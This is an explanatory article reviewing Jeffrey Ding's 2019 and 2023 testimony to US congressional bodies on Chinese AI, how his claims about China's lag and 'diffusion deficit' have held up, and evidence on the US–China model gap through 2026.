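# Jeffrey Ding's congressional testimony and policy commentary on US–China AI competition

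## Who is Jeffrey Ding, and what was he asked to assess?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how China develops artificial intelligence and how widely its economy adopts it. He testified in Washington three times between 2019 and 2023, and each time he argued that people there overrated China's strength in AI. In 2019 he based this on a comparison of American and Chinese research, talent and companies, but by 2023 he focused mostly on which country was better at getting new technology into ordinary businesses.

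When he first testified, Ding was finishing a doctorate in international relations at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. He was also China lead at the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He had earlier worked at the US State Department and the Hong Kong Legislative Council, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the advisory body that had invited him. His best-known work was then *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a long study of Chinese AI strategy. In it he scored China's potential in AI at roughly half of America's and described a strategy that Beijing steers fairly loosely, with ministries, companies, universities and local governments each pursuing their own interests.

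Ding has since moved to George Washington University, where he was still an assistant professor of political science in mid-2026, according to his author's note in *ChinAI #365*. The Oxford group is now a separate nonprofit called GovAI, which lists him on its board of directors.

In 2018 Ding started *ChinAI*, a newsletter in which he translates Chinese writing about AI into English. It had about 4,000 subscribers when he first testified and more than 12,000 by February 2023, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023). Ding's website now gives a figure above 17,000. The newsletter matters to his arguments because much of his evidence comes from Chinese sources. When he told the Commission in 2019 that China was weak in open-source AI software, he relied on a Chinese government white paper to which Baidu, Huawei and Peking University had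 contributed. This is useful evidence, since one would expect official Chinese authors to flatter their own industry. But it needs some discounting, because companies that want state support also have a reason to emphasize how far behind they are.

In August 2026, Ding translated an investigation of Chinese robotics companies by the business outlet LatePost in *ChinAI #372* (Ding, 2026). An investment banker told LatePost's reporters about a robot that spent 15 minutes trying to fold a towel and did not finish, at a company valued at more than 20 billion yuan. Ding aimed the piece at people who bring up robots whenever he argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy. He also teased those people for relying on anecdotes, which is a little unfair because the towel story is an anecdote too. The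 issue's financial evidence is stronger. Unitree, the best-known of the robot makers, earned less than 10% of its 2025 revenue from industrial uses and over 70% from research uses.

### The Commission and the hearing of June 2019

People usually call Ding's appearances congressional testimony, and the phrase covers two rather different kinds of body.

| Date | Body | Subject of the hearing |
|---|---|---|
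| 7 June 2019 | The Commission | China's pursuit of AI, new materials and new energy |
| 24 February 2023 | The Commission | How China educates and trains its next-generation workforce |
| 19 September 2023 | Senate Intelligence Committee | The national security implications of AI |

The Commission has no legislators and no power over bills, unlike the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose senators oversee the intelligence agencies and draft legislation. *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), the Commission's web page for the first hearing, explains that Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects US national security, report every year, and recommend laws or executive action. Party leaders in both chambers appoint its twelve members. So Ding was speaking to people who advise Congress, and whatever he persuaded them of would reach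 lawmakers in an annual report.

The June 2019 hearing covered three sectors in one day, and the first panel was on AI. The transcript, *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2019), shows that both co-chairs expressed concern in their opening remarks. Commissioner Thea Lee called China's "systematic and policy-driven efforts" to gain a decisive advantage a significant threat, and said that continued US leadership was not guaranteed. She pointed to Beijing's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. She also worried that Chinese firms would commercialise discoveries made in American laboratories, partly at the American taxpayer's expense.

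Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland focused on military-civil fusion, the Chinese programme for linking commercial production and research to the armed forces. President Xi Jinping had chaired a special body overseeing it since 2017. Cleveland argued that military needs used to drive technology, but that in these sectors off-the-shelf commercial products increasingly drive weapons development. If so, an American university or company that works with a civilian Chinese partner may unknowingly help the Chinese military. Air Force Times (2019) likewise described the hearing as a debate about civilian technology that China's military could exploit.

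Cleveland then asked the AI panel to assess China's current capabilities, ambitions and limitations, including its market, talent, promotion of national champions and work on technical standards. The witnesses were also to consider how the United States should respond, weighing commercial interests and scientific openness against national security. Ding spoke first, followed by Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who now sits with him on GovAI's board, and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Each had seven minutes, and Ding used most of his to argue that China was not poised to overtake the United States. He attributed the opposite belief to an "AI abstraction problem," in which people use "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, so nobody can test a claim that a country is strong in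 it.

Ding seems to have only partly persuaded the Commission. In their annual report in November, the commissioners noted China's inferior chip industry and its shortage of talent compared with the United States, both consistent with his assessment. But they still concluded, TechNode (2019) reported, that Chinese firms and institutes were advancing uses of AI that could undermine American economic leadership and give China an asymmetrical advantage in war. These findings are compatible because a country can trail overall and still field a few dangerous applications. The commissioners cared more about those applications than about China's overall ranking.

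### The case that China was winning

Most people in the debate then believed that China was close to leading the world in AI, and Ding argued against that view. The Fortune journalist Jonathan Vanian wrote in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it was "conventional wisdom" by the summer of 2019. In his written testimony, Ding cited one book as his example of the hype, *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had once run Google's business in China.

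Lee's argument is stronger than the word "hype" suggests. He held that the big discovery, deep learning, had already been made and was public knowledge, so the advantage would pass from those who make discoveries to those who apply them. Applying deep learning takes lots of data, hungry entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a helpful government. Lee thought China was at least competitive on all of these and ahead on some, above all on data, because Chinese consumers did so much of their daily business on their phones. But he put the United States far ahead in AI for business, for example, and gave China its clearest lead in systems that perceive the world, such as face and speech recognition.

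Two later and weightier publications took a similar line. In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that China had become a rival across the full range of commercial and military AI. They based this on the size of the population generating data, the spread of mobile payments and facial recognition, the number of science and engineering graduates, and the government's evident determination. The National Security Commission on AI, a separate temporary body set up by Congress and chaired by Schmidt, warned in its 2021 final report that China could pass the United States within a decade if trends did not change. It also presented evidence of American weaknesses, especially a shortage of skilled people in government and a dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. Because Schmidt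 was involved in both publications, they carry somewhat less weight than two independent judgments would.

The military side of the case had separate support. In a 2019 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Gregory Allen found that most Chinese leaders saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively, even though some voiced concern about an arms race. China was already exporting armed autonomous systems. Ding cited Allen's report in his testimony, but for a point about open-source software.

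Lee and Ding both hold that applying a technology widely matters more than inventing it, a view Ding sets out in his 2024 book on technology and great powers. They disagree about whether China is good at this. Lee looked at consumer apps in big cities and saw rapid, widespread adoption, while Ding looks at the rest of the economy and sees slow uptake.

### The 2017 plan

Anyone arguing that China would soon lead in AI could cite the AI Development Plan of July 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, promised just that. Ding told the Commission that the plan was the key guiding document of Chinese AI strategy, and that it signalled to officials and companies that AI had become a national priority. The plan set three target dates, each with a rank for China to reach and two sums of money, one for the "core" AI industry and a much larger one for "AI-related" industry.

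| Year | Standing to reach | Core AI industry, gross output | AI-related industry, gross output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In line with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

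Ding read the plan as guidance from the centre rather than a set of orders. Local governments do much of the implementing, with their own money and for their own reasons. In 2018 Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, two thirds of what the State Council wanted the whole national core AI industry to produce in 2020. Anyone who adds up such announcements to measure China's effort will count the same ambition several times and include money that is never spent.

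Standards were another part of the policy he described. Technical standards specify, for example, how systems exchange data or how buyers test them, and a country whose companies write the standards can more easily sell its products abroad. Chinese standards officials published a white paper on AI standardisation in January 2018, and that April Beijing hosted the first meeting of the international committee on AI standards. This was a way to gain influence with fairly few resources in a field that still had few rules.

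Talent was harder to secure. The government had been recruiting scientists from abroad since 2008 through the Thousand Talents programme, and in April 2018 the Ministry of Education told universities to set up 50 AI schools and research institutes by 2020. Ding cited Tsinghua University researchers who found that universities already employed 81.3% of China's AI talent. More institutes would train more graduates, but with so many specialists at universities, companies probably had comparatively few to apply the research.

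### The "national team"

China's AI industry was very young. Ding cited figures from China's Wuzhen Institute which imply that more than half of the AI companies founded in China up to 2016 had started in the preceding three years, and that over 90% of the investment had arrived in the same period. A handful of large firms led the industry, and the press called them the national team. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned four companies to build platforms for others to use, each in a different field: Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. SenseTime joined them in 2018, in computer vision.

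Ding thought Americans misread this as a government choosing champions and shielding them from competition, and the companies' history mostly supports him. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had grown huge by winning consumer markets, with foreign shareholders and overseas stock listings, long before the ministry gave them a title. The title also did not keep rivals out of their fields. In August 2019, two months after the hearing, the ministry added ten more companies to the list, which makes the title look more like recognition for firms that had already succeeded.

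His reading fits SenseTime less well. The company sells facial recognition, and Ding told the Commission that China's strength in that field came partly from an expansive surveillance system and from data-sharing between the Ministry of Public Security and companies. SenseTime therefore owes a good deal to the state, whoever founded it. His reading fits the robot makers in his August 2026 newsletter even less well. State-owned enterprises buy shares in them, set up joint ventures with them and then buy their robots. One company's prospectus lists local governments or state-affiliated bodies as four of its five largest customers. Ding rightly presents this as a reason to distrust the valuations. It also means that his 2019 description of a private, market-tested industry poorly fits at least one part of Chinese AI today.

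Ding also cautioned about the plan as a whole, because earlier Chinese technology plans had delivered less than they promised. For example, the state had backed domestic chipmaking since the 1990s, and the Commission still found the sector wanting in 2019. By the government's own figures, however, the AI plan has delivered more than it promised. Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025), published that December, reported that the core AI industry had passed 1 trillion yuan that year. By January, the industry ministry's estimate for 2025 had risen above 1.2 trillion yuan, or $172 billion, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026). The minister, Li Lecheng, repeated the figure in March and counted more than 6,200 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2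 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

The 1.2 trillion yuan is three times the 2025 target, and it exceeds the 2030 target five years early. Much of the growth is surely real, given the worldwide boom that began with ChatGPT in late 2022, which nobody planning in 2017 could have anticipated. It is hard to tell how much comes from a generous definition of the "core" industry, and the ministry that produces the figure has an interest in the result. Ding's complaint that the word "AI" is used loosely applies to this figure as well as to American fears. The figure also doesn't show whether China met the other half of the 2025 goal, a world-leading level in some fields, which depends on how China compares with other countries.

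## Was China about to overtake the United States in AI?

China had not overtaken the United States in AI by December 2026, so Ding's main prediction has held. He was much less accurate about the size of the gap. In 2023 he wrote that Chinese language models were years behind American ones, but the gap measured since then has mostly been months.

### The AI abstraction problem

Ding cited a House of Representatives white paper as an example of how loosely people in Washington used the word "AI". The paper used China's total spending on research and development as evidence about AI, but that total includes work on drugs, trains and steel, and could double without any increase in AI research.

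His remedy was to split AI into parts that an analyst could measure and to compare the two countries on each. A list of Chinese achievements was not enough, he told the commissioners, since either country could produce a long one. His testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission included these figures:

| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications also filed abroad | 4% | 32% |
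| Citations to AI papers, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| Share of AI practitioners | 13% | 26% |
| Share of AI experts | 2% | 41% |
| Share of AI open-source software mainly developed in the country | 13% | 66% |

### Patents, papers and people

A company pays to file a patent abroad when it thinks the invention is worth protecting there. The 4% figure therefore suggests that many Chinese applications had little value, which is a good reason not to rely on patent counts alone. But it is a poor measure of Chinese engineers' ability, because a firm that sells only in China has little reason to file in America, however clever its invention.

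The citation figures are averages, so a country that publishes many papers can score low even if some of its laboratories are excellent. Citations also take years to build up, so the figures mostly reflect research from well before the hearing.

By 2023, reports that China had passed the United States in elite AI research were becoming common. In his written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) objected that these reports relied on journal articles. He argued that conference papers are a better guide to top AI talent because the field moves quickly, and that the United States published more of them and drew more citations. That argument has since weakened, as China now produces the most AI publications and patents, according to Scientific American's account of Stanford's AI Index. The 2025 edition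 also put China ahead in total citations, though American institutions still supplied more of the hundred most cited papers.

Ding divided AI talent into practitioners, who can apply existing tools, and experts, the smaller group who do leading research. China had half as many practitioners as the United States but only about a twentieth as many experts. The gap in experts would probably remain under many other definitions of the term, but it might not last if researchers moved, because many in American laboratories had studied in China first. The research group MacroPolo, which used a broader definition of top researchers, found that the share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

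### Tools and products

Ding also divided the AI industry into a foundation layer of underlying tools, a technology layer of techniques built on them, and an application layer of finished products. He argued that China was much weaker in the foundation layer, where it was the main developer of 13% of the open-source software. He therefore did not treat Chinese companies' 48% share of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017 as a sign that China was about to take the lead.

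The funding figure covers one year, which a few very large deals can dominate, and it reflects investors' hopes. The software figure is more reliable, but Chinese companies could download American software for free, so the weakness did China little harm as long as they kept access.

Companies have since also begun building products on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and China has gone from weak to strong in this area. Lambert (2026) gives a timeline of the key releases in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. The four entries for 2023 are American or French, and the four for 2026 are all Chinese. Ding counted different software, so these models do not show that his 13% was wrong, but they do show that it was little help in predicting what Chinese companies would build next.

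A shortage of computers is one reason for giving models away. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines.

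### Faces and cars

Finally, Ding compared the countries on particular uses of AI, putting China ahead in facial recognition and the United States ahead in self-driving cars and military patents. This is probably the most useful way to compare them, since a government interested in drones learns little from a lead in facial recognition. But it gives no overall ranking unless someone decides how much each use matters.

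The American lead in self-driving cars has narrowed. Ding told the hearing that "level four" vehicles, which need no human driver within a set area, might be the start of almost a new industry. Both countries now have such an industry. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Baidu reported the same number of fully driverless rides a week that October. Ride counts don't measure how well the cars drive, but they suggest that China isn't far behind.

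### What the commissioners asked

Commissioner James Talent, a former senator, asked whether the two witnesses disagreed, since Ding had described the United States as far ahead of the rest of the world in military AI and Elsa Kania had described a Chinese military that was moving quickly. Both said no. Kania had studied what the Chinese military was planning, funding and reorganising, while Ding had compared what the two countries had already produced.

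Ding's evidence came from an unpublished dissertation by Jon Schmid, who counted military patents with "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract. Between 2003 and 2015 the United States accumulated seven times as many as China. Ding admitted that armed forces do not patent their most important systems, but he argued that their suppliers patent the components. A bigger problem is that the count stopped four years before the hearing, and a running total from 2003 hides any recent surge. Kania added that China is more secretive about military research, so patents and papers tend to understate how much it does.

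Helen Toner, the third witness, thought China had not yet had significant success. Kania disagreed, citing hypersonic weapons and the use of machine learning on satellite imagery. The satellite work is decent evidence, but hypersonic missiles are weak evidence of progress in AI, and counting them as AI repeats the mistake in the House white paper. Kania also called some of the military's AI projects "fairly nascent", which fits Ding's account of 2019 but doesn't rule out significant progress over the following decade.

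Talent also worried that Beijing would let Americans develop the basic technology and then steal it. Toner answered that AI differs from a formula for rocket fuel, which a spy can carry home and use at once. Google and Facebook had released TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software most researchers used to build AI, and everyone's use of these tools gave the companies an advantage that nobody could steal.

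It was a good answer in 2019, but it fits today's language models less well. A company can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. In May 2026 the American developer Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories depend on illicit, large-scale distillation. Ding replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that a company that had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books was perhaps in no position to complain. The jibe is fair, but it doesn't show how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

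Commissioner Michael Wessel thought data was the greatest vulnerability. Hackers had already stolen records from the health insurer Anthem, and he worried that the driving data collected by companies like Waymo could be stolen too. Ding agreed that security mattered but assumed Google would protect such valuable data. Commissioner Thea Lee wondered whether companies and the government might each be leaving data security to the other.

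Ding then questioned whether China had much of a data advantage. Waymo, for example, got many of its driving miles from simulation. He argued that a large population of phone users is worth less if a company with enough computing power can generate its own data. He added that American researchers often had access to Chinese medical data through university partnerships, but accepted Wessel's point that the Chinese government controlled how they used it.

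Later events have supported his point about simulation. At a Beijing conference in early 2026, Chinese executives named limited computing capacity and US chip export controls as key obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

Commissioner Roy Kamphausen asked whether Ding was arguing on America's behalf, and what Chinese scholars would say to him. Ding answered that Chinese analysts tended to play down their country's strengths, then gave arguments against his own view. He said new technology gives latecomers an opening. For example, a shift to chips customised for AI could let new firms compete with established American designers. America might also go on inventing while China put the inventions to use faster, though Ding doubted this and still does.

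Ding also warned the commissioners that the United States may have overestimated Soviet technology after the 1957 launch of Sputnik, and that the American reaction may have raised the risk of war. Commissioner Fiedler, however, recalled that Washington had underestimated how quickly China could modernise its military, and Kania said that when she began her research, most specialists deeply doubted that the Chinese military could innovate at all.

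### "Years, not months"

Four years later Ding made a much more specific claim, which has held up worse. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued that fear of China should not stop Congress from regulating AI. They wrote that China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors" in large language models, the text generators behind products like ChatGPT. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

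They gave several reasons:

- Chinese laboratories relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research. The authors compared them to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream.
- Celebrated Chinese models had disappointed. WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it reached that number by combining several models. Baidu launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples, and users found that it stumbled on basic maths.
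- China could not make the best chips. The authors found 17 Chinese models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese-made ones.
- Censorship forced companies to make their chatbots cautious. One Chinese chief executive joked that the models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

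Ding repeated the claim to the Senate that September, adding that China lacked high-quality training data in its own language. He said the American lead should last. Many others agreed about the size of the gap. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in early 2024 that China was at least two years behind in generative AI, and a writer for Fortune (2024) agreed with Tsai after attending a Shanghai AI conference that July.

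Within months, a small Chinese company, DeepSeek, made these estimates look far too long. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of tests compiled by SemiAnalysis, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons step by step before answering. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the best public American models.

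DeepSeek alone does not prove that the article was wrong in June 2023, because the gap could have closed since then. Figures from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, are stronger evidence that it was. In January 2026 Epoch put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. On that measure the gap was never as long as two years, even when Ding and his co-authors were writing. But OpenAI's GPT-4 was then only three months old, and nobody could yet know how long a Chinese company would take to match it.

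The facts in the article were mostly sound, but its authors drew the wrong conclusions from them. Reproducing published research is quicker than discovering it, so China's dependence on foreign ideas is a better reason to expect it to stay second than to expect it to be years behind. Censorship also mattered less than they thought. The American start-up Perplexity retrained R1 to remove it and offered the result to its users. The shortage of chips was their best reason, and Chinese developers still complain about it.

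### How far behind is China now?

Estimates from 2026 differ partly because researchers compare different models. Epoch's seven-month estimate is for the gap between the best models from each country. Other researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Those comparisons are relevant to China only because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute has looked specifically at Chinese open-weight models, and NDTV reported its results.

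| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, from any country | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
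| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, which is Chinese, and public closed models | 93 days |

Raschka's figure depends a lot on the date. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when the company released its weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because time had passed. His method also leaves out unreleased models. American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true gap longer.

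*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking or growing. The AI Security Institute's figures show it shrinking, but the Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026) found that, over the previous year, American companies had regained some of their advantage, and pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both could be right if Chinese companies are catching up on ordinary tests while American companies pull ahead in a few difficult and dangerous skills.

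None of this means China has overtaken the United States. Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and on Raschka's scale Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with 368 points to Kimi's 337. Chinese models lead among open-weight models, where Kimi is about three months ahead of the best American one, but they trail the best closed models. The suggestion by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that Chinese models may have caught up or even pulled ahead is therefore true only of open-weight models.

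On one index, the American lead has also narrowed to a single company. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when the model appeared in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55. OpenAI's and Google's leading models scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Chinese executives still don't expect to pass the United States soon. Justin Lin, who then ran Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, The Decoder reported.

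### Ding's response

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek's success in January 2025 with an essay calling for tighter controls on chip exports. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which would make even a short lead decisive. Ding's rebuttal focused on that date. He wrote that people had been telling him human-level AI was two years away ever since he started working on AI governance in 2017. This is a reasonable objection to Amodei's forecast, but it doesn't explain how a Chinese company had come so close so soon.

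He quoted the rebuttal again in ChinAI in May 2026, when Anthropic published a new paper on competition with China. By then he was willing to suppose that Chinese models might be close to American ones, but he disputed the assumption that China would therefore also win at using them. He did not repeat his estimate of "years, not months" there, although he had given it to senators in the same testimony in which he urged them to keep calm about China.

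## Why does Ding judge countries by how they spread technology?

Ding believes that a country becomes rich and powerful by using new technology throughout its economy, and that inventing it matters much less. This is why reports of better Chinese models did not change his mind about who would win. His historical argument is fairly persuasive. His evidence that China is bad at spreading technology is weaker, because much of it was already old in 2023 and some newer evidence contradicts it.

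### From invention to growth

Ding gave the Commission an early version of the argument in June 2019, when he said in answer to a question that steam took 80 years to have a major effect on the economy and electricity took about 40. If AI is similarly slow, a lead in research in any one year does little to decide the competition between the US and China.

By 2023 he had turned this into a full theory, which he presented to the Commission that February in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023) and adapted for the Senate in September. It starts from the claim that sustained economic growth decides which countries become great powers. A general-purpose technology such as electricity can produce that growth, but only once businesses in most sectors have learned to use it. How fast they learn depends on the country's inventiveness, education,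 openness to trade and the institutions that carry ideas from laboratories to companies. So a country can be excellent at inventing technologies but slow to use them, and anyone who judges it by its breakthroughs will overestimate its future growth.

Ding uses "innovation capacity" to mean a country's ability to produce inventions that are new to the world, and "diffusion capacity" to mean its ability to spread and adopt them. China's diffusion deficit is the gap between the two.

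He cited two economic studies in support. One estimated that 93% of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. The other found that later productivity correlated more closely with measures of how widely people share information about new products and processes than with research spending or patents. Both suggest that analysts overrate invention. But the 93% figure also helps the case for China, since a country that can import most of the knowledge it needs loses little when another country invents something first.

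Ding conceded that the two capacities usually go together, because the inventors of a technology have a head start in using it. He also limited his argument to economic growth, saying it has less bearing on military power, national prestige and control of supply chains, where it may be right to focus on innovation. That is a big exception for a witness addressing the Commission and then the Senate Intelligence Committee. But he added that an army can be the first to field an advanced weapon and still take a long time to get it to most of its units.

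### Three industrial revolutions and the Soviet Union

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding's book, presents the historical evidence from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it spread machinery across many industries. In the second, Germany had the most celebrated chemical discoveries, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses of all kinds adopted computers more widely and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

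Ding attributes the winners' success to training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Britain did this through mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures, and the United States later did it through computer science degrees. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), he told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo that technological leadership depends less on having a brilliant Silicon Valley than on connecting it well to places like Iowa City, where Ding grew up.

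Ding used the Soviet Union as a warning to Congress. He argued that analysts who looked at Soviet research and inventions after the Second World War overestimated the country's technological strength, because its economy was poor at putting new technology to use. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he linked America's Cold War success to its more decentralised system.

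The Soviet case shows that a diffusion deficit can matter, but it is a poor guide to China. Soviet factories had planned targets, few competitors and little foreign trade, while China has fiercely competitive private companies and trades with almost every country. Ding himself lists openness to trade among the things that help technology spread.

### The index calculation

To show that China had a diffusion deficit, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted the indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's ranks within each group. The innovation group included, for example, the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group included the strength of the links between universities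 and businesses, because he judged that it goes along with a country's ability to spread new technology. The full research is in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), which first appeared online in 2023.

| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
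| China's gap behind the US | 1.9 | 20.3 | |

China almost matches the United States on innovation but trails it by about 20 places on diffusion. The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, though it is not usually seen as a country that struggles to adopt technology. Size probably explains part of this drop. A very large country can easily produce three outstanding universities and three companies with huge research budgets, while small rich countries often do better on measures of how well the average business or household is served. China's gap with the United States is therefore more informative than its own 33-place drop.

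Averaging ranks also hides how far apart countries are. A difference of 20 places could reflect a wide gap or many nearly identical countries in between. One very bad result can drag down a country's average, so a country that ranked 20th on four indicators and 120th on a fifth would average 40th. The result depends on how Ding grouped the indicators, and reasonable people could group them differently.

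The bigger difficulty is that China was much poorer per person than the United States. Poorer countries tend to have worse internet access and fewer businesses that can afford new software, so the calculation may partly measure income. Ding could fairly reply that we should expect low incomes in a country that has not yet spread technology widely. But in that case the deficit might shrink as China grows, and a single year's index can't show whether it was shrinking.

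### How old was the rest of the evidence?

Ding supported the index calculation with other figures, which he divided between his two testimonies of 2023.

| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| World rank for access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Share of firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the US share | Over 85% |
| AI papers written jointly by companies and universities | 2015–2019 | Less than half the US number | Most in the world |
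| Universities meeting a basic standard in AI | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

The cloud figure is the most relevant, because most companies that use AI rent it over the internet instead of running it on their own machines. The university figure is less relevant than it looks, because it measures research, and Ding's theory is about the ordinary engineers who apply other people's research. The standard was also low, since a university met it by employing at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference.

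Ding acknowledged that China had spread some technologies very successfully, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail. He thought that these were exceptions and that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software.

Data from 2015 to 2021 can support a claim about China's institutions, because school systems and links between universities and companies change slowly. Some of the best evidence of this kind came from Scott Rozelle of Stanford University, another witness at the February 2023 hearing. He said that only three in ten Chinese workers had attended high school, compared with 70% to 80% in wealthy countries. Robin Cleveland, who had worried about military-civil fusion in 2019, opened that hearing by wondering whether Americans were overstating the threat from China, according to the transcript, *China's Challenges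 and Capabilities in Educating and Training the Next Generation Workforce* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023).

The same data are much weaker evidence for a claim about AI in 2023, because none of the figures in the table measures how many businesses used AI and all of them predate ChatGPT. For language models, Ding relied on what he called preliminary research, which suggested that China had a large "implementation gap" in making them affordable for small and medium-sized businesses. In the essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he blamed regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people as well as the slow uptake of earlier digital technology.

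### Robots, shops and subscriptions

Ding's evidence is most clearly out of date on industrial robots, which he had named as something Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and it now has more of them per factory worker than the United States. Most of these robots, however, are conventional arms that weld or lift and need little AI.

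Small businesses have also done better than he expected, at least in online retail. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (2026), Barwick, Fang and colleagues studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its sellers' software in 2024. They compared sellers that adopted the AI with similar sellers that did not, all with annual sales below 5 million yuan. Adopting the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly because orders rose by 47%, and the smallest firms gained the most in proportion to their size. Sellers using the AI put more information in their listings, changed them more often and spent less staff time on each order.

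This is strong evidence that small Chinese firms can profit from AI, and it fits poorly with both Ding's theory and his view of China. The platform developed the tools centrally and delivered them to everyone, so the shopkeepers apparently did not need their own AI engineers. But the result covers only one platform in consumer e-commerce, where China was already strong. An estimate of adopters' gains also doesn't show what share of Chinese businesses have adopted AI.

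Ding still sees a large American advantage. In a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he said China significantly trails the United States in cloud computing and in basic tasks such as digitising business records. He added that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models, which is one reason Chinese laboratories invest less. But willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of use, because many Chinese models are free to download and a company can use one heavily without buying a subscription.

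American adoption is hardly complete either. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding noted that the Trump administration's AI action plan describes slow adoption as the main bottleneck. He welcomed the attention but thought the administration's other policies would harm diffusion far more than the plan could help it.

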